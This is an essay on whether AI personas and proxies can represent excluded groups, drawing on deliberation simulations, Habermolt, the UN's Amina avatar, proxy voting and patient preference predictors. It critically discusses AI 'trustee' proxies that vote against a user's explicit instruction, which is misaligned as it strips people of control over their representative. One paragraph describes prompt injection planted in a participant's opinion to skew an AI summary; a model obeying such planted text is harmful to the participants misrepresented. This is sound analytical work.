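A guardian might want more than a poll, since people can change their minds when they hear each other's reasons. Several researchers have therefore put language models into discussion groups. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports results from 1,980 runs with five agents each, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. In a third of the runs, the agents only answered surveys, as a baseline. The discussions in the other runs were about as respectful and well reasoned as human ones, scoring 2.94 on a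 scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.98 for people.

The agents' views differed much less than those of the human participants. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two participants' survey answers. In the human assemblies, this distance fell from 18.8 to 17.6. In the model groups, it rose slightly from about 6.5, roughly a third of the human figure. He also measured whether people who agree about the considerations agree to a similar extent about what to do. This measure rose by about 0.10 in the human assemblies, but by only 0.03 among the agents that received detailed instructions on how to deliberate.

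The figure of a third needs care because the agents in these runs had no personas. Most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions, so we would expect little disagreement. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting figure only to about 9.5. In a smaller trial of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents profiles based on clusters of real assembly members' answers. Their diversity then rose to 27.7, well above the human level, so agents can be made to disagree. But discussion still did not bring the agents' reasons and conclusions closer together, although it had done so for people.

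Jang and colleagues compared simulated discussion with real discussion. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In such a poll, organisers survey a panel of citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss it, and survey them again. Among panel members who took a side, 57 per cent wanted to resume construction at first, 59.3 per cent after studying the materials, and 59.2 per cent after three days together.

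The researchers built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. They chose the records to match the panel's initial opinions. Before any discussion, the share of agents in favour of resuming construction ranged from 29 to 89 per cent across the six models. The agents then read short summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six for three rounds. Afterwards the share was between 31 and 49 per cent, so all six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the panel recommended. When the researchers asked the models directly what the panel had recommended, all six answered correctly.

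The agents often changed position, but other agents' arguments had little influence on these changes. Jang and colleagues reran the discussions with each agent able to see only its own earlier contributions, and the final shares were within nine percentage points of those in the original discussions. They also gave the agents a single argument against their position under different labels. Between 81 and 93 per cent switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own earlier statement. Fewer switched when it was labelled as a fellow participant's than when it had no label.

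When two groups in the first survey differed by more than five points, most models correctly identified which group favored the reactors more. The test was quite demanding, since the agents had five facts about each person and a short summary, while the real panel had experts to question and three days to talk. But a government that had run this simulation in 2017 instead of the poll would have stopped building the reactors, wrongly believing that the public agreed.

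### Habermolt in use

The Korean agents had no one to correct them, but users of Habermolt can read what their agents write. When Low and colleagues analysed the site in May 2026, it had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. They could not directly measure whether an opinion was faithful to its user, so they looked at how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. If agents draw on what they have recorded about different people, their opinions should differ.

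Low and colleagues converted each opinion into numbers representing its meaning and calculated the similarity of each pair, with a maximum score of 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes, without the user, had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without the user began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar, at 0.747, so the similarity probably isn't caused by one particular model.

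Only 33 opinions followed an interview, compared with 766 that agents wrote alone. People who sit through an interview may also already have more distinctive views. Low and colleagues warn that diversity is an imperfect sign of faithfulness, because users may really agree with one another, and that they cannot tell which part of the process makes the opinions alike. Still, their suggestion that the model's usual view of a topic is replacing the user's is plausible and fits what Jang and colleagues found.

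Agents with longer profiles of their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly closer to everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15). Low and colleagues caution that users with long profiles might be a narrower set of people. But a long profile can also lack relevant information. An agent might have pages on its user's job and family but nothing about her view of nuclear power, and it would then have to guess.

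The site's joint statements have a similar weakness. Low and colleagues compared ten methods of producing such statements across ten discussions, and the site's own method was rated the most representative. Its statements were also vague, scoring about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A statement that named who should do what by when would have lost some of the agents' support. All these scores came from two other language models, whose ratings differed sharply for some of the methods, and nobody asked the users whether they recognised their views in the statements.

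Users could in principle fix their agents' mistakes, but of 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The figures don't show whether the others were satisfied or never looked. The absence of petitions from Manchester was ambiguous in the same way. When a user corrects her agent's notes, the site applies the change only to future discussions, so she has to find and fix each old opinion herself, which takes more work the more her agent has done for her. Low and colleagues warn that agents that misrepresent people could "quietly distort collective outcomes while creating the appearance of broad participation."

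### Speaking up for people who are not in the room

A model can be of some use without accurately predicting a group's views. If it only suggests objections an absent person might raise, the people in the meeting can consider them and reject them. Jang and colleagues think suggesting objections may be a better use for simulated discussion than forecasting what the public will decide.

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) used a program to suggest what absent people might say at a three-day student assembly on how a university should reduce its carbon emissions. The 19 delegates were undergraduates who already cared about the subject, and nobody represented the university's staff or its neighbours. During a one-hour session, the delegates spent half an hour in small groups drafting questions for a panel of experts while the program transcribed their discussion. It then described three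 people missing from the conversation whom the plans might affect. The delegates picked one and read what that person might disagree with, what the delegates had overlooked, and a question the person might ask.

The delegates agreed that the tool had sparked discussion of missing perspectives, giving that statement an average rating of 6.16, apparently out of 7. After reading about a small business owner called Tony, one student remarked that Tony did care about climate change but could not afford to act on it. At least two groups put questions about the cost to small businesses on their final lists, in words close to the tool's suggestions. Another student realized that a maintenance worker would know more than the campus president about where the campus wasted energy.

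Most of the program's questions did not make the final lists, and some delegates found them too general. The delegates reported more sympathy for people who disagreed with them than they had before the assembly, but the tool may not have been the cause. They had also talked to each other all day, and there was no comparison group without the tool. Fulay and Roy did not ask any business owners or maintenance workers whether the personas were accurate, though the university presumably employed maintenance workers nearby. One delegate worried that such a tool might become a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people, and the researchers share this concern.

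Ravi and colleagues ran a controlled trial of a tool that plays recordings of real people. They asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring that would win as much support as possible from 90 people the researchers had interviewed. All the students could see how predicted support changed as they revised their proposals, but only some could click on a person and hear a minute or so of interview explaining that person's position. These students reported understanding other people's perspectives better, and their proposals acknowledged more points of view.

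Hearing a real person is better than reading about an imaginary Tony, but errors are still possible. The model selects clips that support its prediction. If it wrongly classifies a man as supporting a higher minimum wage, the student will hear, in his own voice, the parts of his interview that fit the mistake, and will have no reason to doubt the prediction.

### Groups with little to check a model against

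Researchers found the errors in these models by comparing them with real votes, survey answers or interviews. Such records are often scarce for excluded groups, and some cannot exist. Qi and colleagues tested their models only on people who had voted for one of the two main candidates, because no one else had a vote to compare with the prediction. They also left out groups with fewer than 30 respondents. Both decisions were sensible, but the test could not detect errors about foreign residents who cannot vote for president.

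Small samples make the problem worse. If a poll finds a group evenly divided, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way with 2,000 respondents and about ten with 89. A model's estimate for the smaller group could therefore be several points off without anyone being able to confirm the error. The group may also have written little of the model's training data. Wang and colleagues point out that 37 per cent of the world's people have never used the internet, and that training data probably leaves them out. A model may still produce fluent answers about these people, based on what others have written.

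Even a large survey can mislead if people are afraid to answer honestly, as Harriet Taylor Mill suspected many wives were. If a pollster had questioned them in 1851 with their husbands listening, a model judged by how closely it matched their answers would have scored best by reproducing their caution.

A survey of an excluded group would therefore help a great deal, though anyone who had one could read the answers without a model. The model would add something only if its success on the survey's questions carried over to questions the survey didn't ask. The results for Brazilian voters' choices give some reason to hope that it would, at least where the model has learned from each person's earlier decisions. The results for the Korean personas, which were based only on descriptions, are less encouraging. Their answers differed from the public's by 11 points on whether to protect the environment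 through stricter penalties or voluntary efforts, but by 45 points on housing, and a minister could not have told from their answer to the first question that the second would be so far off.

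## Whether an AI model of an excluded group is a virtual representative

A minister who consults simulated citizens about housing still makes the policy herself, so it is not obvious that the simulation represents anyone, even when its figures are right. In Pitkin's two examples of representing, a map shows a city to an engineer planning a road but does not act for the city, whereas an attorney can sign a contract that binds his client. People can use an AI model of an excluded group either to inform a decision or to act for the group, and the objections to it depend on which use they choose.

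### Four uses of a model

An AI model can replace a survey. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. Axios did not at first mention that the finding came from Aaru, a New York company that questions AI personas instead of people (Key, 2026, *It's kind of like magic*). *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*, an opinion piece in The Straits Times, objected that public opinion has value only as a summary of what real people believe. A simulated poll is a forecast of what a real poll would find. If the forecast is bad, it misinforms readers about patients, but nobody has acted in the patients' name.

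Officials can also use a model as an adviser. The United Nations University, a UN-linked research institution, has built one as an experiment. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht 2025) describes "Ask Amina", an avatar representing a Sudanese refugee in Chad's Metche camp. AI agents collect and organise material about people in her position, and a language model searches this collection when an aid worker asks a question. The avatar correctly answered 16 of 20 questions from four surveys, but with so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. In a conversation recorded for 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, the avatar responded as Amina, describing how she fled Al Junaynah in June 2023 and tried to keep her children safe.

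An aid agency that relied on Amina would still decide how much food to send. The refugees did not elect the agency, so it would be their guardian, and Amina would be one of its sources of information.

A model can contribute to a debate, as a program did in Fulay and Roy's student assembly by suggesting what an absent business owner might object to. Flechtner distinguishes tools, which help people reason but leave the judgment to them, from "epistemic agents", whose contributions carry weight of their own. The program was a tool, because the students could ignore it. It would have become more than a tool if the organisers had refused to invite a real business owner because the assembly had supposedly already heard from one.

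Finally, a model can vote on people's behalf. When people invest through a mutual fund, the fund's manager votes at the shareholder meetings of the companies it holds, usually without knowing what the investors want. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes training an AI proxy on each investor's stated preferences and letting it vote for that investor. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a political proxy that would follow every issue on the ballot and vote in real time.

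A model represents a group when decision-makers count its output as the group's own contribution, such as a speech or a vote. If the group also had no part in choosing the model, the representation is virtual. A model used as a survey substitute or an adviser is not normally a virtual representative, but an official can make it one by treating its answers as consultation with the group.

Burke and Dulany thought a guardian could speak for people who had not chosen him because he shared their interests. Nobody claims that a language model shares a group's interests, such as a stake in the price of bread. Those who defend using one as a representative keep the doctrine's conclusion but justify it by the model's accuracy instead.

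### Applying the old tests

Suppose a city has 90,000 citizens who can vote and 10,000 foreign residents who cannot. The council is thinking of ending the night buses, which many foreign residents take to cleaning jobs, and using the savings to cut local taxes. It consults an AI model of the foreign residents, which correctly predicts that four fifths of them oppose the plan.

Dulany's shared-burden test applies to the people who use the model, but makes little sense for the model itself. Dulany wanted guardians to share the burden because he assumed that they would otherwise save their own money at other people's expense. The model fails the test because it pays no taxes and takes no buses, but it has no money to save, so it does not need that restraint. The councillors do need it, because most of their voters would benefit from the tax cut and would not notice the loss of the buses. The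 model's prediction does not change this.

Burke's condition of sympathy is harder to assess. In his account, sympathy helped a guardian to know what people wanted and made him care whether they got it. Although it is disputed whether language models feel anything, a good model could predict a cleaner's anger at losing her bus without feeling sympathy for her. But even a correct prediction would give a councillor no reason to care about her anger.

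Burke also thought that virtual representation needed some basis in actual votes, and this objection applies fully to the model. He relied on candidates getting to know Catholics while asking for their votes. The foreign residents can't vote, so councillors don't need to visit them, and the model gives councillors one less reason to. An Irish Protestant could have learned a great deal about Catholics from a good model without ever meeting any.

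Albrecht (2025) reports in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* that some of the aid workers, mediators and development experts who saw Amina demonstrated at a workshop had a similar worry. They feared that personas could distance decision-makers from the lives of people in a crisis, or make those people's suffering look milder than it is.

James Mill's test is whether one person's interests include another's, as he thought a father's included his daughter's. An AI model fails this test because, as far as anyone can tell, it has no interests. It therefore lacks a father's reason to protect his daughter, but it also lacks competing interests, such as a wish to leave more to a favourite son. In 1870 few men in Parliament, if any, had no stake in who owned wives' wages. A model trained on what wives had written could at least have reported their views without having a financial stake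 in the outcome.

Mill's main premise, that people with unchecked power use it for their own benefit, still applies to whoever trains the model and gives it instructions. If the husbands had commissioned the model, they could have trained it on the letters of wives who were content.

### The interests of developers and officials

Fulay and colleagues call AI representatives "incorruptible", and nobody can bribe a language model with a pension or a seat in the Lords. But the people who build and run it make many choices that affect its answers, and some of those choices are easy to mistake for technical details.

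In the proposal for investors, each investor's weight is her share of the money in the fund. The model estimates the probability that she would support a given proposal, and the fund multiplies each probability by the investor's weight and adds up the results. Fulay and colleagues let the fund use the probabilities as they are or first round each one to a yes or a no.

| Investor | Money in the fund | Weight | Probability of support | Rounded |
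|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | £6,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bashir | £3,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Clara | £1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The fund finds 57 per cent support with the raw probabilities and 40 per cent with rounded ones. If it votes with the majority, it supports the proposal under the first method and opposes it under the second, although the model's predictions about the three investors are the same in both cases. A manager who knew both totals could pick the method that gave the result she wanted.

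Choosing a different model can make an even bigger difference. The six models that Jang and colleagues tested gave such different estimates of initial support for Korea's reactors that a minister could choose the model whose estimate best suited a favourite policy. Pollsters who question real people have some of this freedom too. The Straits Times piece describes an experiment in which Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave five pollsters the same election data. Their judgment shifted the results by up to five percentage points, but they all had to start from the same people's answers.

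Outsiders can also interfere through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction to the model in text it has to read. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks using data from a British deliberation experiment in 2023. An attacker could write an opinion designed to make the model that summarises the discussion exaggerate one side or leave out another. The attacker does not need to corrupt an official or persuade any participants.

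Developers may usually be honest, since a company that sells predictions wants them to be right, at least where customers can check them. It can learn from an election result how well it predicted voters. It has much less to fear from errors about people who do not vote, such as the foreign residents, who neither buy its predictions nor vote for its customers. No election will expose those errors, and the customer may not care about them.

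### What better prediction would repair

According to a study covered in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), digital twins do not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they are based on. But if models improved until they were almost never wrong, a devoted guardian who had misjudged a group would have no excuse for continuing to do so. With such models, Mill's well-meaning members of Parliament could have asked how a strike looked to the strikers, and relatives could have guessed patients' wishes more accurately. This would be a real gain, because ignorance did a lot of harm in the cases of guardianship discussed so far.

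Better prediction would not help with a guardian who does not care enough, like the half-committed legislator who already knew how many inspectors the workers needed. It could even make an excluded group worse off. Suppose that a government wants as much money as possible from a colony. If the tax goes above a certain level, the colonists will boycott its goods and pay nothing. The government does not know that level, but thinks that it is equally likely to be anything between 2 and 10 shillings a household. If it sets a tax of t shillings, where t is between 2 and 10, the chance that the colonists pay is (10 − t)/8, so it can expect

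t × (10 − t)/8

shillings from each household. This is highest when t is 5. The colonists then pay five times in eight, and the government collects a little over 3 shillings on average. With a perfect model of the colonists, it could find the exact level in advance and charge that. It would collect 6 shillings on average, nearly twice as much. The colonists would be spared some boycotts, but they would lose the protection that they had enjoyed because the government was unsure how far it could push them.

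Grenville had no such model of Boston in 1765. If he had, he might have found a stamp duty low enough that Americans would complain but still pay it. Campaigns and governments are already interested in such predictions. Key reports that the British company Prime Radiant is developing synthetic respondents to advise canvassers, street by street, in a mayoral election. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* lists anticipating a backlash as one way agencies might use simulated opinion. A campaign that learns what worries a street may fix the problem because the people there have votes, but a government that predicts a backlash from people without votes may only learn how to avoid the backlash.

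### Correcting and dismissing the agent

Low and colleagues complain that people whom researchers simulate cannot "see, sanction, or correct" the simulation, even when it may affect their lives. Low and colleagues' own site, Habermolt, lets a user rewrite or withdraw whatever her agent submits. Because she chose the agent and can dismiss it, it is her delegate rather than a virtual representative, and she has more control over it than any voter has over a member of Parliament.

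Albrecht recommends something similar for Amina on a collective scale. Refugees would have the right to approve, modify or reject the way a persona portrays them, and refugee-led organisations from Darfur would review it. This is a sensible check, but it raises the same question about the organisations. A refugee who never chose the organisation has to hope that its leaders understand her and will speak up for her.

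Even if an excluded group has complete control over the agent, the complaint about domination may remain almost as strong. In Pettit's version, that complaint concerns the people who make the laws, and the group cannot remove them by dismissing its spokesman. The American colonies had spokesmen of this kind. Their assemblies appointed, instructed and paid agents in London, and could replace them. In February 1765 Benjamin Franklin, the agent for Pennsylvania, and three others called on Grenville to argue against the stamp tax. Grenville heard them out and went ahead with it. Although the colonists had an able delegate whom they could recall at any time, Parliament could still tax them as it pleased.

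An agent that the group can dismiss addresses more of the complaint when it holds a share of the power. If the foreign residents each had a vote in council elections and could hand it to an AI proxy or take it back, they would have as much control over the council as the citizens. But that control would come mostly from the vote, and the proxy would only save them time.

How much freedom a proxy has also matters. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that researchers usually treat AI representatives as delegates, scoring them by how well they reproduce what people say they want. It urges researchers to consider the benefits and risks of models that act as trustees, serving people's best interests even against their immediate preferences. Fulay and colleagues likewise suggest that a proxy might one day vote as an investor would if she had far more time and knowledge.

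This could help an investor who has no time to read hundreds of proposals, but it weakens her power to correct the proxy. Suppose she tells it to vote against a merger, and it votes for the merger because it predicts that she would approve if she understood the accounts. She can hardly prove the prediction wrong, because it is about a better-informed version of herself who will never exist. Inglis reasoned the same way in 1831 when he said that members of Parliament legislated for people's wants and not their wishes. A trustee she can dismiss is still less worrying than Inglis's House of Commons was to a Manchester weaver, who could not dismiss anyone.

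Fulay and colleagues accept that people must be able to authorise their representatives and hold them to account. They also warn that a proxy may predict some groups better than others, and that investors who leave everything to it may stop paying attention.

### What people lose when a model takes part for them

Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* develops that second worry into an argument against AI representatives in general. It distinguishes two purposes of politics, collecting people's preferences and forming citizens. On this view, citizens become better judges of public questions by arguing with their neighbours and living with the result, and no system that predicts their opinions can have that effect on them. The essay cites Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer on American democracy, who valued juries for what they taught the jurors, although judges were quicker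 and made fewer legal mistakes. John Stuart Mill objected to rule by even a perfect despot for much the same reason.

The objection about lost civic education applies to a personal delegate as well as to a model that the group never chose, because in both cases the person does not take part herself. How strong it is depends on what she would otherwise have done. When Vanguard, a large American fund company, let some of its investors choose how it should vote their shares, only 2 per cent signed up. Most of the rest would have left the vote to a manager anyway, so they would have missed little civic education by using a proxy. Excluded groups have often been much keener to take part. Women spent decades organising petitions and speaking in public to get the vote, and a model that stated their views for them would not have made up for the loss of that experience.

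*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives AI a larger role. It argues that nobody can definitively locate the people's will, and that this protects the people because they can always reject any account of what they want. It therefore proposes AI "reflectors", which would give the public an approximate, non-partisan picture of itself alongside the pictures offered by elected politicians. Citizens who disliked the AI's picture could object and vote against anyone who acted on it, but an excluded group could object and not vote, and the government might prefer the AI's picture to what the group itself said.

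### Beside a vote or in place of one

A council that lets foreign residents vote could still use an AI model of them between elections, much as politicians use polls. If the model's predictions were badly wrong, the residents could vote against the councillors who had relied on it. A council that uses the same model to justify denying them the vote leaves them without that check. Its argument is the same as Inglis's about Manchester, except that the model's predictions, rather than the member for Liverpool, stand in for the people who are excluded.

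Governments would be more likely to slide into such a policy than to announce it. Pereira and Xing, in *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, expect organisations that can simulate public responses to hold fewer interviews. They argue that people judge a policy partly by whether they feel consulted. An adviser quoted by eWEEK fears that AI systems will make decisions by default "because they are convenient, not because they are legitimate". People on the wrong side of the digital divide cost less to simulate than to visit. OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns governments not to let efficiency reduce their efforts to engage with citizens, especially this group.

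Thompson's reply to James Mill works well against a government that defends excluding a group on the grounds that it has a good model of them. Thompson asked why, if husbands and wives had the same interests, wives should be the ones to lose the vote. Similarly, if a model can stand in for the foreign residents, another could stand in for the citizens, probably more accurately because there is more data about them, and the city could cancel its elections. Citizens who would object to this are conceding that they value voting more than having their votes accurately predicted.

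A city might try to fix the model's lack of power by giving it the residents' votes. Suppose two candidates for mayor, Ortiz and Park, win 46,000 and 44,000 of the citizens' votes. The city adds 10,000 votes for the foreign residents and divides them as the model predicts the residents would vote, 3,000 to Ortiz and 7,000 to Park. Park wins by 51,000 to 49,000. This is better than using the persona as an adviser, because candidates now have a reason to promise night buses.

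But they have that reason only if the promise affects the model's predictions. A candidate might do better by finding out which survey the developer uses, or by befriending the developer, who in effect controls a tenth of the votes. Errors also matter more. If this model overstates Ortiz's support by 13 points, about as much as real models erred on Native American voters, Park gets only 5,700 of the 10,000 votes and Ortiz wins by 50,300 to 49,700. The residents could prevent this mistake by voting themselves, and if the city is willing to count 10,000 votes in their name, it is hard to see what it gains by not letting them cast those votes.

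People who have a vote but do not use it differ from excluded groups such as foreign residents, who have no vote to delegate to an AI agent. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes research in which AI representatives voted in place of people who had abstained. This worked better for abstainers than for arbitrarily chosen voters. Voting methods designed to be fairer than simple majority rule were also better at keeping winning projects that would have lost without the abstainers' simulated votes. An abstainer who is merely busy could authorise an agent in advance. But some people abstain on purpose, as a protest or because they dislike every option, and it would be wrong to count their abstention as support for the option a model predicts they dislike least.

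### Patients who can no longer be asked

The arguments for prediction look much stronger when nobody can ask the person concerned. If a patient is unconscious after a stroke, someone else must decide whether to put her on a ventilator. Relatives are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, but they often guess wrong.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" to help families choose treatment for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in various conditions, then look for characteristics, such as age or religion, linked to particular answers. Doctors would enter a patient's details and tell her family what people like her usually wanted.

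The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared this to convicting a defendant on statistics alone. Suppose that 80 per cent of women of the patient's age and religion would refuse the ventilator. The family may be right to bet that she would refuse it too, but the figure has no connection with anything she thought or valued. Supporters of the predictor can answer that basing a wrong guess on a daughter's memories does not make it more respectful. If the aim is to give the patient what she wanted, there is a strong case for using the more accurate method.

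Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a different method in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would train a language model on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and on records of her earlier medical choices. The prediction would then depend on what she had written and done, not only on her demographic group. If this works, it answers much of Sharadin's objection. But most people write very little about ventilators, and a model trained on cheerful messages to friends might generate a fluent argument for treatment that did not reflect the patient's views. Her family would find such an argument hard to reject, especially if it sounded like her.

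Some patients also care about who decides. Surveys have found that many want their relatives to have some leeway, even if the relatives would not choose exactly as the patients would. A doctor who let the model overrule such a patient's husband would be ignoring one of her wishes, even if the model predicted her choices more accurately than he did.

The usual argument for these predictors depends on the patient being unable to decide. She has no present judgment for the model to displace, and anyone deciding for her would have to guess anyway. But foreign residents and refugees can say what they want. One participant in the workshop on Amina observed that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Treating them like an unconscious patient assumes, without saying so, that they are unfit to judge, which is what John Adams argued about poor men.

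A patient can also choose her predictor while she is well. She can decide what it may read, test it on a few questions, and say whether its answers should inform her family's decision or override it. It would then be her authorised representative, though she could not correct it once she was unconscious. The foreign residents could authorise an agent in the same way, and they could keep correcting it.

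### Where no vote is possible

Some people can judge for themselves but temporarily cannot be consulted. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016 in West Africa, interviewing people could spread the disease, and aid workers who did not understand local beliefs about health struggled to contain it. Albrecht thinks personas could help in such emergencies. A relief team that must decide immediately where to put a clinic might reasonably consult one, as long as the alternative is a guess by someone who has never been there. People at the workshop also suggested using personas to test aid workers for bias before they met real refugees, which does not require anyone to treat the persona as a spokesman.

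Once the roads reopen and refugees can be reached, there is no longer an excuse for consulting a persona instead. Amina's makers could check its answers only because somebody had already surveyed refugees, so in that case at least it was possible to ask them. Albrecht also notes that refugees may mislead aid workers who control access to food, which is a reason for caution about their answers. But a persona cannot easily avoid this problem, because much of the research it draws on may come from interviews with people who had the same reason to mislead.

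Unborn people cannot vote on decisions that will affect them, and governments already guess what they will want, so a model that reminded a legislature of them during a debate on nuclear waste would not take anyone's place. It might help the legislators as the imaginary business owner helped the students. But we cannot ask people who will be born in 2150 for their views, so if a developer gave the model a strong dislike of buried waste, or none at all, the people it was supposed to represent could not correct it.
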